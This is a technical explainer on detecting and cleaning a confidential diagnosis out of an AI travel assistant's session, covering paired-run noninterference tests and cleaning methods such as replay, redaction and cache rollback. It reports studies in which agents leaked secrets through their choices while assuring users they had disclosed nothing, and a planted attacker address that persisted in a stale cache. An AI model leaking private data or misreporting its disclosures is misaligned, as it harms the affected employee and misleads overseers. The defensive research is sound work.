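The company can begin by listing everything the assistant's program wrote after step 4 that a model might read again. That includes the summary from step 10, the note from step 11, any memory entry the program prompted before compaction, and whatever the hotel agent saved after step 9. Each later summary may have absorbed an earlier one, so the company has to check every summary up to the present.

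Someone allowed to know the diagnosis should then read each record in full, looking for details that are harmless alone but reveal it in combination. They should also look for tasks such as "still to do: inform the travel desk", even if these name no condition, and for requests attributed to the manager that the manager never made. Comparing the summary with the manager's original messages will quickly reveal those requests.

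If the summary is encrypted, the company can test it by questioning a copy of the session that has no access to email, search or other agents. "What should I keep in mind when booking for Karin?" is a better question than one that mentions epilepsy, because it doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The company should ask the same question of an agent that never read the file, a method the next section describes. If the copy mentions seizures or medication, the summary contains the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the summary may still contain the diagnosis, so the company should discard it if repeating the work is practical.

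The note from step 11 is easier to replace. The assistant needs to remember who is traveling, when, and which flights it has found. A program can fill in those fields from the booking records, without showing a model the old note, and then delete the note. If the company keeps a copy as evidence, it should store that copy where no agent's memory search can reach it.

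## Testing for influence that quotes nothing

Suppose the company has searched every log, summary and note for Karin's diagnosis and deleted the copies it found. The recommendation from step 12 still names two of her colleagues and gives their language skills as the reason. To learn whether the diagnosis affected that choice, the company has to compare the assistant with one that never read the diagnosis.

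### What a text search misses

An agent can reveal a secret by choosing an option. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had web-browsing agents learn a private fact on one website and then do a task on another. The user had told the agents not to give personal details to any website. In one scenario, an agent learned which organization the user belonged to, such as a trade union, and then registered the user for a community event. The form had a separate route for each organization and a general route that worked just as well. Agents picked the route that matched the user's organization in 90.3% of sessions.

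Across 20 scenarios and six models, agents that had a secret revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. In about a third of those sessions, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing.

*SPILLage* (2026), a study of oversharing by web agents, classifies leaks by whether they occur in text or actions and whether they are explicit or implicit. The table applies these categories to the travel assistant.

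| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Searches for "travel insurance epilepsy" | Asks a hotel how far it is from a neurology clinic |
| Action | Ticks a box for travelers with epilepsy | Looks only at daytime flights |

A search for exact words can miss everything in the right-hand column, and a filter on written text can miss everything in the bottom row. Tone and omissions are even harder to search for. For example, the assistant might call Karin "reliable on local projects" and her colleagues "ready to travel", or leave her off a list of reserves without comment.

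A model that judges whether a message discloses something does better than a word search, but it still misses a lot. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a shopping agent a user's background, including private facts that the purchase did not require. An observer model then read everything the store would see and guessed which of two backgrounds the user had. In sessions where a disclosure judge had found no disclosure, the observer was right roughly 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. In one case, the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

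The researchers also trained an agent to stop mentioning private facts. Mentions almost disappeared within 16 training steps, but the observer could still tell the backgrounds apart until the agent stopped answering the store's assistant altogether.

### Noninterference

In 1982, the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer precisely defined the property the company wants to check, which they called noninterference. A system has this property if changing a secret changes nothing that an observer without access to the secret can see. For the travel assistant, the secret is Karin's diagnosis. The observers are the manager, who sees the recommendation, and the travel desk, which sees the bookings. Human resources does not count as an observer because it is allowed to know the diagnosis.

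A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between two single runs proves little. The definition for agents compares probabilities instead. Let P₁ be the distribution of everything the manager might see when the file contains the diagnosis, and P₀ the distribution when it doesn't. He and colleagues require that

TV(P₁, P₀) ≤ ε

for every observer who may not know the secret, where ε is a small tolerance. TV, again the total variation distance, equals the largest gap between the two distributions in the probability of any one event.

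The company can't measure the total variation distance directly, because it covers everything the manager might read. But it can pick one event, such as the assistant passing Karin over, and measure how often that happens with and without the diagnosis. The true gap between those two rates can't exceed the total variation distance, so a measured gap clearly above zero shows that noninterference fails. A measured gap near zero shows much less, because the diagnosis may have changed something else.

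### A paired-run test for Karin's trip

In the invented example, the company returns the assistant to its state before step 4 and runs it through to the recommendation, 100 times with Karin's real file and 100 times with a copy that omits the diagnosis. The other four files, the model version and the instructions stay the same. The email and search tools return stored replies, so the test does not send the diagnosis to anyone.

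The exposed assistant passes Karin over in 68 runs and the unexposed one in 50. The effect is the difference between the two rates:

0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

Another 200 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.068

An approximate 95% interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.05 to 0.31. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the groups differed only in the diagnosis, the company can conclude that reading it made the assistant less likely to choose Karin. The size of the effect is much less certain and could be anywhere from one extra rejection in 20 runs to almost one in three.

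The test does not establish whether Karin's diagnosis was the reason she lost the trip on the day in question. The unexposed assistant passed her over in half its runs, so up to 50 of the 68 rejections might have happened anyway, and at least 18 would not have. It chose her in the other 50 runs, so the diagnosis could have changed at most 50 of the rejections. Leaving sampling error aside, the chance that the diagnosis caused a particular rejection is therefore between 26% and 74%. More runs would not narrow that range much, so it makes sense to redo the decision without waiting for proof that the diagnosis affected the original one.

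### How many runs a smaller effect needs

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more runs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. The table assumes that the unexposed assistant passes over Karin in half of its runs and that the company wants an 80% chance of a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| True difference | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | About 115 |
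| 0.10 | About 385 |
| 0.05 | About 1,560 |
| 0.02 | About 9,800 |

Even the test in the example was a little small for the effect it found. If the exposed assistant had passed Karin over in 54 runs instead of 68, the interval would have been −0.10 to 0.18. The company could not have concluded that there was no influence, because that interval includes an effect as large as the one in the original example. It should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter and choose the number of runs accordingly. Adding runs until the interval excludes zero would produce too many false alarms.

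Repeating one task 100 times also measures the diagnosis's effect on only that task. The company should vary the request, for instance by changing the destination or assigning the diagnosis to a different employee, and look at each version separately. If the diagnosis counts against an employee for long trips and in their favor for short ones, the average effect could be close to zero.

### Passages that sway a decision without bearing on it

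*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, September 2026) provides the best direct evidence that this kind of influence is common. The researchers gave models the same decision with and without a passage that supplied no good reason to change it.

The main test had 24 everyday workplace decisions, each with a cautious and a less cautious option. In one, an arts center has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Some models first read an invented insurer's bulletin about industrial procedures that started well and later failed. Others read a version in which the procedures kept working. Neither version mentioned greeting cards, and both stated that they were not recommendations for any particular workplace.

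The researchers ran eight models on these decisions and five open models on two further tests, which had correct answers.

| Outcome | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Less cautious choice, after reading about failures | 43.4% | 18.9% |
| Less cautious choice, after reading about successes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Wrong product chosen | 9.1% | 19.9% |
| False claim accepted | 13.7% | 28.2% |
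| True claim accepted | 88.6% | 88.8% |

The largest shift was in GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time without a bulletin and almost never after reading about failures. In the product test, a shopper wanted the cheapest item that met a list of requirements. Reading reviews that discussed only things like packaging and the politeness of customer service more than doubled the rate of wrong choices. Other people's failures might justify some extra caution, but these reviews gave no reason to choose a different item.

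Reviews that criticized the wrong product raised the probability of the model choosing it by 17.1 percentage points, almost as much as reviews that praised it (19.2 points). Which product the model read about seems to have mattered more than what the review concluded. The travel company could therefore add a third group of runs in which Karin's file contains an unremarkable note of the same length, such as one about a wrist she broke years ago. If that note shifts the choice as much as the mention of her epilepsy does, the assistant is reacting to extra text about Karin and not to her diagnosis in particular.

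Even neutral text may influence a model. In a separate test with real Reddit posts, passages that took no side on remote work moved the models 7.9 points toward favoring it, though the interval included zero.

### The same passages delivered through a tool

The travel assistant gets Karin's file from a tool, while the main tests put the bulletin in a user message. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the 24 decisions on the five open models with the bulletin delivered as a tool result. Four of the five still became more cautious after reading about failures and less cautious after reading about successes. For those four, the shift toward caution was 8 to 22 points, compared with 18 to 42 points when the bulletin came in a user message. The fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, became 14 points less cautious after reading about failures.

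Delivering the text through a tool weakened most of the effects but did not remove them. The comparison used only one answer format, and it changed both the text's position and its label, so either or both could have weakened the effects.

Telling the models to evaluate outside information critically had a similarly partial effect. It reduced the influence of the negative bulletins by about 37%, with some statistical uncertainty, but did not reduce the influence of the positive ones. It also lowered the rate of less cautious choices from 43% to 34% when there was no bulletin, so part of the apparent improvement came from a change in the baseline. A company that adds an instruction such as "ignore medical information" should therefore rerun both groups with it. Otherwise, it could mistake a general change in the assistant's choices for protection.

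The researchers also read 48 reasoning traces from one model. In every trace, the model used the bulletin to support its recommendation, and in 25 it did so after acknowledging that the bulletin was limited evidence. But in one of them, the model had made the same choice without the bulletin. Whether a trace cites an item does not establish whether the item changed the decision.

The study tested single decisions in short conversations, using passages that were not secret. It did not measure whether a private record's influence grows or fades over a twelve-step task.

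### Secret words in stories

A secret can show in many more places in open-ended writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 words they used included "violin" and "invoice". None of the stories contained its secret word, but one whose word was "violin" described a stringed instrument with a warm amber glow.

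To measure this, the researchers showed a second model, the reader, two stories whose writers had different secret words, and asked which story went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For five of the seven writers, the reader was right between 64% and 79% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was right 42% and 45% of the time. A score reliably below 50% also shows influence, because reversing every answer would do better than chance. A test that counts only scores above 50% as influence would have missed it in these two models.

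A test that asks the reader to name the secret would also miss this influence. With 20 guesses per story, the reader found GPT-5.4's secret word in one case out of 30.

Stronger instructions mostly changed the direction of the influence. When the researchers told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, the reader's score fell to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about lighthouse keepers for at least 10 of the 15 words, but not when the secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had read several of its stories could have identified that secret because the lighthouse keeper was missing.

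Holtzman and West then told each model to avoid its secret word by focusing on a decoy word, which it also had to keep out of the story. With Llama 4, the reader's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, but the reader matched the decoy to its story 71% of the time. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. The decoy did not redirect Sonnet's stories. When the reader had to name a word, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 stories and the decoy in nine, but never both in the same story.

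The decoy partly hid the secret by putting another influence in its place. That might be acceptable in a story, but in the Osaka decision, telling the assistant to focus on language skills could hide the effect of the diagnosis and distort the choice in a new way. The researchers did not test decoys on decisions or realistic secrets.

Short jokes showed no leakage. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, which left the secret nothing to influence. For the same reason, an email built from fixed fields should be safer than a free-form one. The smallest models tested also showed no leakage, so a test on a small model may not show how a larger one behaves.

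### Does forbidding a subject make it stronger?

People who try not to think about a white bear may think about it more. If models worked the same way, telling the assistant to disregard Karin's epilepsy would be worse than giving it no instruction. Two studies of this question seem to disagree, mainly because they make different comparisons.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, they asked a model to describe an Arctic scene and either told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left bears out of the prompt. They then used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal values, to estimate how strongly the concept was present.

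The forbidden concept was far easier to recover than one the prompt had never raised, but generally harder to recover than one the model had been free to mention. A general rebound would require the forbidden concept to be the easiest to recover. The researchers found this in some individual measurements, but not consistently. In one early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average score was 0.79 for forbidden concepts, 0.76 for mentioned ones and 0.16 for absent ones.

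With the instruction in place, no output named the forbidden concept. The outputs were still slightly closer to it in meaning than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it, but the study can't show that the internal traces caused this difference.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reported a rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely each model was to produce the word next. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. The rebound was strongest when the added text was about a related subject, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

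Their main measure therefore compares a recent prohibition with a distant one. It does not compare forbidding a word with openly mentioning it, so the result is compatible with that of Ramnauth and Scassellati. Both results suggest that forbidding something by name makes it more available to the model than never naming it.

The story experiment also suggests that, if the diagnosis has to stay in the context, an instruction to disregard it is more likely to help somewhat than to backfire. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to keep it secret, the reader matched it to the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Asking for secrecy cut this by 20 to 27 points for three of the models and by much more for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus. Removing the diagnosis is better, and the company should not introduce the subject to an agent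 that has never seen it. That includes keeping the word "epilepsy" out of the unexposed assistant's instructions in a paired test.

### Checking the test itself

A difference between two groups of runs may have nothing to do with the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of agent runs that differed only in a private value. No run disclosed the value. A simple classifier used features such as the number of tool calls to tell the two runs in a pair apart. At one point in the conversations it was right 56.6% of the time, more often than chance would explain. But the researchers had always generated the same member of each pair first, and they concluded that they could not separate the effect of the secret from that of the order. The company should generate exposed and unexposed runs in random order.

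Shuffling the labels afterwards, a common check, did not expose this problem because it also destroys any pattern that the order created. A better check is to run the whole test on two unexposed groups, with the same schedule and scoring. If the company repeats this many times, about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. A much higher rate means that something other than the diagnosis is separating the groups. Repeating the full test many times may be too expensive, but even a few comparisons can reveal a serious fault.

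Small technical details can change a test's results. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) reran a security test after changing only a number that the Python programming language uses to order some of its data. This changed the order in which agents saw their tools, and up to 17% of an agent's results changed. The overall success rate of the attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because many of the changes canceled out. A stable average can therefore hide changes in individual decisions. Bounite and Iklassov recommend measuring how much results differ between reruns with identical settings, then treating only larger differences as informative.

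The test also needs several probes, because any one of them can miss an effect. The company could record who gets the trip, ask the assistant to score every candidate, and have a blind reader guess which recommendations came from the exposed group. It should also vary the wording. In the passive exposure study, the average effect of the negative bulletins on the open models ranged from 8 to 24 points depending on the answer format. But more probes bring more false alarms. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. The company should name its main outcome before the test and treat unexpected effects on other outcomes as reasons to run a new test.

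Blind readers, whether models or people, need checking too. When Holtzman and West presented pairs of stories in only one order, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time. They canceled this bias by showing every pair in both orders. Ogundoyin and Ikram had a judge model look for secrets that someone could reconstruct from harmless-looking messages. It reported 550 cases, but manual checks rejected all of them.

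The company should save every raw reply and keep failed runs separate from real results. In the security test, an agent whose server had rejected every request received a perfect score because no attack had succeeded. Raw replies revealed the formatting mismatch that had hidden disclosures in the AfterDeleteBench study by Saleh and colleagues. If the assistant crashes more often with Karin's full file, counting crashes as rejections would make the file appear to increase rejections. Dropping crashes without reporting them could also hide a real effect of the file.

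At least one measure has to count the assistant's choices, because its own account of whether the diagnosis affected them is unreliable. In some of the browser sessions, agents wrote in their memory that they must not share the secret, and in 56.7% of those sessions they revealed it anyway.

### When the agent should be influenced

A paired run can show that an item changed a decision, but not that the change was wrong. If the assistant reads a confidential safety report about a carbon monoxide leak at a hotel in Osaka, it should book a different hotel, and it would be alarming if the test found no difference. The assistant may have to keep the report secret from the travel desk, but it can still use the report when choosing a hotel.

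The same applies to some planted text. If an agent recognizes an attack on a supplier's website and stops using the site, the planted text has influenced it, but the agent is avoiding a known danger. A company that counted every difference in behavior as damage would penalize the agent for being careful.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) allows for this by defining noninterference with permitted leakage, which compares only cases in which the permitted information is the same. Suppose human resources has decided that the assistant may know that Karin needs daytime flights, but may not use her diagnosis to choose who travels. The company gives the requirement to both groups and the diagnosis to only one. Any effect of the requirement on flight times appears in both groups and cancels out. If the assistant still passes Karin over more often when it has the diagnosis, the permitted information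 can't explain the gap.

Some influence will remain visible to others even when the agent uses only what it is allowed to use. He and colleagues prove that what an observer can learn about a secret has two parts, one that any agent completing the task must reveal and one that it could avoid. The travel desk will see the daytime flights and may wonder why. If the company can't accept even that, it has to change the task, for instance by having human resources book Karin's flights.

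Before it sees the results, the company should write down which decisions the item is allowed to affect. Otherwise, it will be tempted to call any difference it finds legitimate. For example, the carbon monoxide report may affect the choice of hotel but not the choice of traveler, and a diagnosis may affect flight times but not who goes to Osaka.

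## Cleaning a session that has already read the material

The company still has to organize the trip, and its assistant has already read Karin's file. Discarding the session and starting again would mean repeating all the work, which could be a serious loss if the task has run for days. Options that change less of the session avoid some of that repetition, but they tend to leave more of the diagnosis in it.

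Yao and colleagues judge every option by whether the cleaned agent behaves like one that never read the item, which is the standard behind a paired run. The table lists the options from least to most change.

| Option | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to forget | Adds an instruction to disregard Karin's medical information | Every copy stays where it was |
| Delete the memory record | Deletes the entry from long-term memory | The running session stays as it was |
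| Redact the source | Removes the personnel file from the context | The reasoning, draft email and summary stay |
| Remove derived records | Also deletes everything the assistant produced from the file | Useful work disappears too |
| Rebuild from redacted text | Deletes "epilepsy" throughout the transcript and has the model reread the rest | Paraphrases and earlier choices stay |
| Replay | Returns to the end of step 3 and reruns the later steps with a redacted file | Messages and queries already sent stay sent |
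| Restart | Reruns all 12 steps with a redacted file | The same, at a higher cost |

### Results by method

Yao and colleagues compared these options in 280 sessions based on three public test suites. In the 100 sessions from LongMemEval, the item was a personal fact from the agent's long-term memory. In the 100 from ToolSandbox, it was an identifier that a tool returned. In the 80 from AgentDojo, which has messaging, office, banking and travel tasks, the item also arrived in a tool result. The agent then used the item in at least one reply and, in some suites, also in a summary or a plan. Each session ran for 12 turns after the item arrived, half of them unrelated to it.

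At that point the researchers copied the session, cleaned each copy by a different method, and made a new request. The request usually invited the agent to use the item, for example by asking it to book an appointment near the user's home. They counted a leak if the item appeared in the answer, a tool argument or anything the agent saved to memory. They also measured how far the agent's tool calls differed from those of a restarted agent, with 0 meaning no difference. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

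| Method | Leaks, LongMemEval | Leaks, ToolSandbox | Leaks, AgentDojo | Difference from restart | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Redact the source | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove derived records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
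| Rebuild from redacted text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |
| Restart | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record gave exactly the same results as doing nothing, because the session had already read the record. In ToolSandbox, 98% of the leaks under these two methods were in tool arguments that determine where an action goes, so a check on the agent's replies would have missed them.

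Removing derived records and rebuilding from redacted text both eliminated leaks, but the agents then acted differently from restarted ones. The rebuilt agents' actions differed slightly more than those of agents that had forgotten nothing. Only replay matched a restart in both leaks and actions.

In the same experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, redacting the source also failed, with leaks in 84% to 100% of sessions, and replay again produced none. The 39% for AgentDojo in the table is specific to Llama, since both other models leaked in at least 92% of those sessions.

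### Telling the agent to forget

The 0% for the instruction to forget on AgentDojo is misleading because the new request in that suite never called for the item. Yao and colleagues therefore questioned 30 sessions from each suite in six ways, including a direct question, a request to list what the agent knew and an unfinished sentence for it to complete. Every agent that had received the instruction revealed the item in response to at least one of the six. When asked what they had been told to forget, agents revealed it in 87% to 100% of sessions.

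*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also do badly. They placed 135 requests to forget something in 50 simulated conversations, the longest about 3,500 turns. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.6-Luna answered 27% of the follow-up questions as the request required, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 54%. DeepSeek also forgot too much. It failed 81 questions about facts the user had wanted to keep, 66 of them by giving a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

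Adding a separate memory system did not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues tested six, and the best combination of system and model fully satisfied two of the 135 requests to forget an item. The standard was strict, since the agent also had to resist five kinds of attempt to extract the item and still remember three unrelated facts. But some failures were basic. The simplest system could not delete anything and stored the request to forget as one more memory.

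*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) suggests why suppression is fragile. Models that researchers had trained to "forget" on request still computed the answer internally and switched to a refusal only in their last layer.

### Redacting the file and what came from it

Redaction can work if the company does it before the agent writes anything based on the source. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, removing the source at that point left no leaks. Once the agent had written an answer, a plan and a summary, the leak rate after removal was still between 33% and 97%. If the company notices the problem at the end of step 4, it can replace Karin's file and carry on. Replacing the file is no longer enough by step 5, because the assistant has already compared the candidates.

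Deleting the derived records as well removes those later copies, but the assistant then lacks records that an unexposed assistant would have, such as a comparison of the candidates and a list of flights. These missing records account for the difference of 0.22 in the table. After Saleh and colleagues removed tracked summaries in AfterDeleteBench, they rebuilt them from the remaining sources, which restores some of the missing material.

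Rebuilding from redacted text keeps more of the work, but it fails when the agent has already paraphrased the item or acted on it. A search for leaked text can't detect either problem.

### A preference that redaction missed

In the revoked-preference experiment described earlier, an agent chose between two providers after a user withdrew an objection to one of them. Yao and colleagues ran 30 episodes, each with the providers listed in both orders.

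| Method | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% |
| Rebuild from redacted text | 100% |
| Redact the source | 80% |
| Replay | 32% |
| Restart | 32% |

No agent stated the revoked reason, so every method would have passed a text search. But rebuilding removed the forbidden words without changing the agent's behavior.

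The researchers then added the unwanted provider's name to the list of words to redact. Avoidance fell to 35% for the rebuilt agents, close to the 32% for a restart, but stayed at 80% when only the source was redacted. Redaction can remove this kind of influence if it covers everything the agent has written and the company knows exactly which words to look for. In Karin's case, the company could list "epilepsy" and "seizure", but it is unlikely to think of listing "better suited to local projects".

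Yao and colleagues report no result in this test for removing derived records, and the experiment covers only one kind of choice. The experiment still gives the company a good reason not to treat a redacted transcript as proof that the assistant's next decision will be fair.

### Why replay reaches a clean state

The argument for replay begins with a simple description of an agent. Let R_t be the agent's state after step t, including its context, its plans and its KV cache. Let o_t be what arrives from outside at step t, such as a user's message or a tool's result. Then

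R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where F represents the model and the program that runs it. Let T be the number of steps so far and τ the step at which the agent first reads the item. Now imagine a twin that receives the same inputs, except that the item is missing at step τ.

The agent and its twin start from the same state and receive the same inputs until step τ, so their states before that step are identical. The company can keep this part of the session, which is steps 1 to 3 in the travel example.

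From step τ onward, the model reads its whole state at every step. Some of what it writes may be unrelated to the item; the assistant might have listed the same airports whether or not it knew about Karin's epilepsy. But to certify that, the company would need to know which parts of the context the model had used, and ordinary logs don't record this. Yao and colleagues prove that without this information, no one can certify anything beyond the part before step τ as clean.

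To reach the twin's current state, the program restores the state from the end of step τ − 1 and runs everything from step τ onward with the item removed. This takes

T − τ + 1

steps. In the worst case, no exact method needs fewer, because the item has changed every saved state from step τ onward. The program has to compute each of the twin's states from the one before.

The assistant read Karin's file at step 4 of 12, so replay takes 12 − 4 + 1 = 9 steps. If it had first read the file at step 10, replay would take 3. A restart takes 12 steps in either case. If the program has no saved state from the end of step 3, it can replay from an earlier one, which is just as clean but adds steps.

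### How much replay saves

In the main comparison, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, while a restart recomputed 1,235. Most of that reduction needs no special method, because Yao and colleagues cut the restart average to 202 tokens by reusing cached values for the unchanged beginning of the session.

The further reduction to 133 came from reusing the wording of later turns unrelated to the item. The test program had information about which turns were unrelated, but a company usually won't. When every later turn depended on the item, replay took the same amount of computation as a restart with a cache. A customer of a commercial service can get most of the benefit by resending the clean steps unchanged, if the provider's cache has not expired.

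Replay also saves more tokens when the agent read the item later in the session. In LongMemEval, replay took 1,218 tokens when the item was in the first turn and 162 when it was in the last, while a restart without a cache took 1,330 in both cases.

### Returning to the blocked email

Restarting at step 7, where the filter blocked the email, would leave the sensitive material in the session. The state at the end of step 6 already includes the personnel file, the comparison of candidates and the search for daytime flights, so the assistant could write another email about the diagnosis or pass Karin over again. An operator may still be drawn to step 7 because the problem became visible there, and rerunning steps 7 to 12 takes six steps instead of nine. The new session might also look cleaner, because its transcript would no longer show a block.

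The starting point is different if the model generated the item itself. For example, the assistant might guess at step 5 that Karin has epilepsy because of the neurology appointments it read at step 2. It could make the same guess again from the same calendar, so the company has to treat the appointments as the item. That makes τ = 2, and the company has to replay 11 steps with a calendar that shows only when people are free.

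Returning to step 7 is right if the assistant invented the diagnosis while writing the email and nothing earlier suggested it. Even then, the company should change something before the rerun, such as by having the program build the email from fixed fields. An investigator can seldom be sure that the diagnosis first arose in the email, because it may have come up earlier in reasoning that the provider hides.

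### Replaying recorded messages

"Replay" can also mean having the model reread the old conversation with the item removed, without generating its own messages again. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) tested this on Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that compresses much of what it reads into a running numerical state. In all 80 test conversations, replay produced the same internal state as in a model that had never read the item.

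The methods that need less computation didn't fully clean the session. After an instruction to forget, the model still gave the item in 33 of 40 conversations. Hiding the item from the model's attention prevented this in all 40, but someone who already suspected the right answer could still find evidence of it in the model's probability scores. Testing for that evidence distinguished the cleaned model from one that had never read the item with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ramesh also tried partial replay, recomputing the first half of the later conversation and correcting the rest mathematically, but the typical difference from the clean internal state was still 56% of its original size.

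This version of replay leaves the assistant's later messages unchanged. That is fine if they contain nothing derived from the item, but Karin's assistant wrote a comparison, a draft email and a summary after reading her file. If the model reread those, the diagnosis would be back in its context. The company needs the version that Yao and colleagues tested, in which the model regenerates anything that may depend on the item.

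### Rolling back the cache as well as the text

A company that runs its own model also has to check that the cache goes back to the same point as the transcript. Some programs keep the cache between turns to save time, and deleting messages from the transcript doesn't change the cache. In experiments from *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), an agent read text that named an attacker as the recipient of a sensitive document. The program then rejected that part of the session, removed it from the transcript and had the agent send the document.

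Agents that kept the old cache sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't contain the attacker's name. When the cache was rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, they never sent it to the attacker. Of the seven open models, two sent the document to the attacker in all nine of their cases, and three never did.

The problem also occurred with LangGraph's rollback feature, which restores LangGraph's own records but doesn't control the model's cache. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14 out of 45 cases. Cutting the cache back to the right point or loading a saved copy from before the rejected text worked as well as rebuilding it. Servers that reuse cached values only for text in the new request don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown.

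Other researchers have tried to repair the cache without replay. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that changing the source's values, like deleting them, leaves its influence in the values for later text. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to Qwen3 8B that replaces the source's values with ones that counteract its effect. This matched full recomputation when the model had to find a number in a long text. It was less accurate when the researchers removed misleading passages or malicious tool instructions, though recomputation took 2.9 to 10.7 times as long. KVEraser also leaves in the context any summary the model has written, so it would not be enough for Karin's session.

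### Deleting a message and everything derived from it

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) takes a different approach, designed for chatbots that remember a user for months or years. In an August 2026 test with Gemini 3.6 Flash, the user mentioned living in Paris, asked some questions about the area, and then deleted every message that contained the word "Paris". Answers about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user later asked for a job application that included a preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

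For each new request, Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, finds up to five similar past messages and gives the model only those. It records which messages the model read before writing each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM deletes every reply that used it, then every reply that used those replies, and so on.

Ohrimenko tested the system with simulated users who stated ten facts about themselves and then asked for one to be deleted. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models could still answer questions about the deleted fact.

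| System | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with a request to remove the fact | 96% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No memory at all | 1% | 1.7% |

With DeLLM, both models still answered every question about the other facts correctly. In a smaller test, deleting messages by similarity alone matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so many other messages that the model could answer just 26% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

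DeLLM works well because the model reads little at a time. An ordinary agent reads its whole context at every step, so the same rule would delete everything the travel assistant produced from step 4 onward. Ohrimenko and Yao et al. agree on this point. DeLLM stops after deleting, while replay does the work again, so if DeLLM deleted the recommendation at step 12, the manager would be left without one.

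A company could still use this idea when it designs an agent. If the step that looks up flights receives only dates and cities, a later problem with Karin's file doesn't affect that step, and the company can keep the flight results. The drawback is that the agent may need information that the search didn't find. On one set of long conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 84% when the model read everything. On another set, with longer facts, DeLLM did better than the model did with the full history.

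The experiments tested whether the model could answer questions, not whether a deleted fact still affected its choices. Ohrimenko leaves agents that use tools to future work. DeLLM also doesn't track connections between the user's own messages. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but has separately mentioned running by the Seine, the message about the Seine stays unless the search finds it.

### When the assumptions behind replay fail

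Replay depends on knowing where the item came from. The program that Yao and colleagues used labeled each source automatically, but an investigator may have to work out the source from logs. A language model can help. *ElephantAgent* (2026) reports a test of one attack in which a model identified the right step in all 10 trials. An investigator who is unsure which of two steps is right should start from the earlier one. This may take longer, but starting too late would leave the item in the session. Other clues can also remain, such as the neurology appointments in Karin's calendar after the diagnosis is removed from her file.

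The proof also assumes that everything else the agent received would have been the same without the item. That isn't true in the travel example, because the diagnosis led the assistant to search only for daytime flights at step 6. If the program feeds it the old search results, the diagnosis will continue to limit its options. The program should reuse a stored result only if the assistant makes exactly the same call again, and otherwise run the new search. Human replies are harder to handle. If the manager had asked why there were no overnight flights, that question would make no sense in the new session. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such cases.

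Randomness matters less. When replayed and restarted agents used the same random numbers, they produced identical text in all 450 comparisons. A commercial model will usually give a different answer each time, so a replay gives the company one of the answers an unexposed assistant might have given. In the invented paired test, the unexposed assistant passed over Karin half the time. A replay that passes her over again therefore doesn't mean the cleaning failed, and the company shouldn't keep rerunning it until she is chosen.

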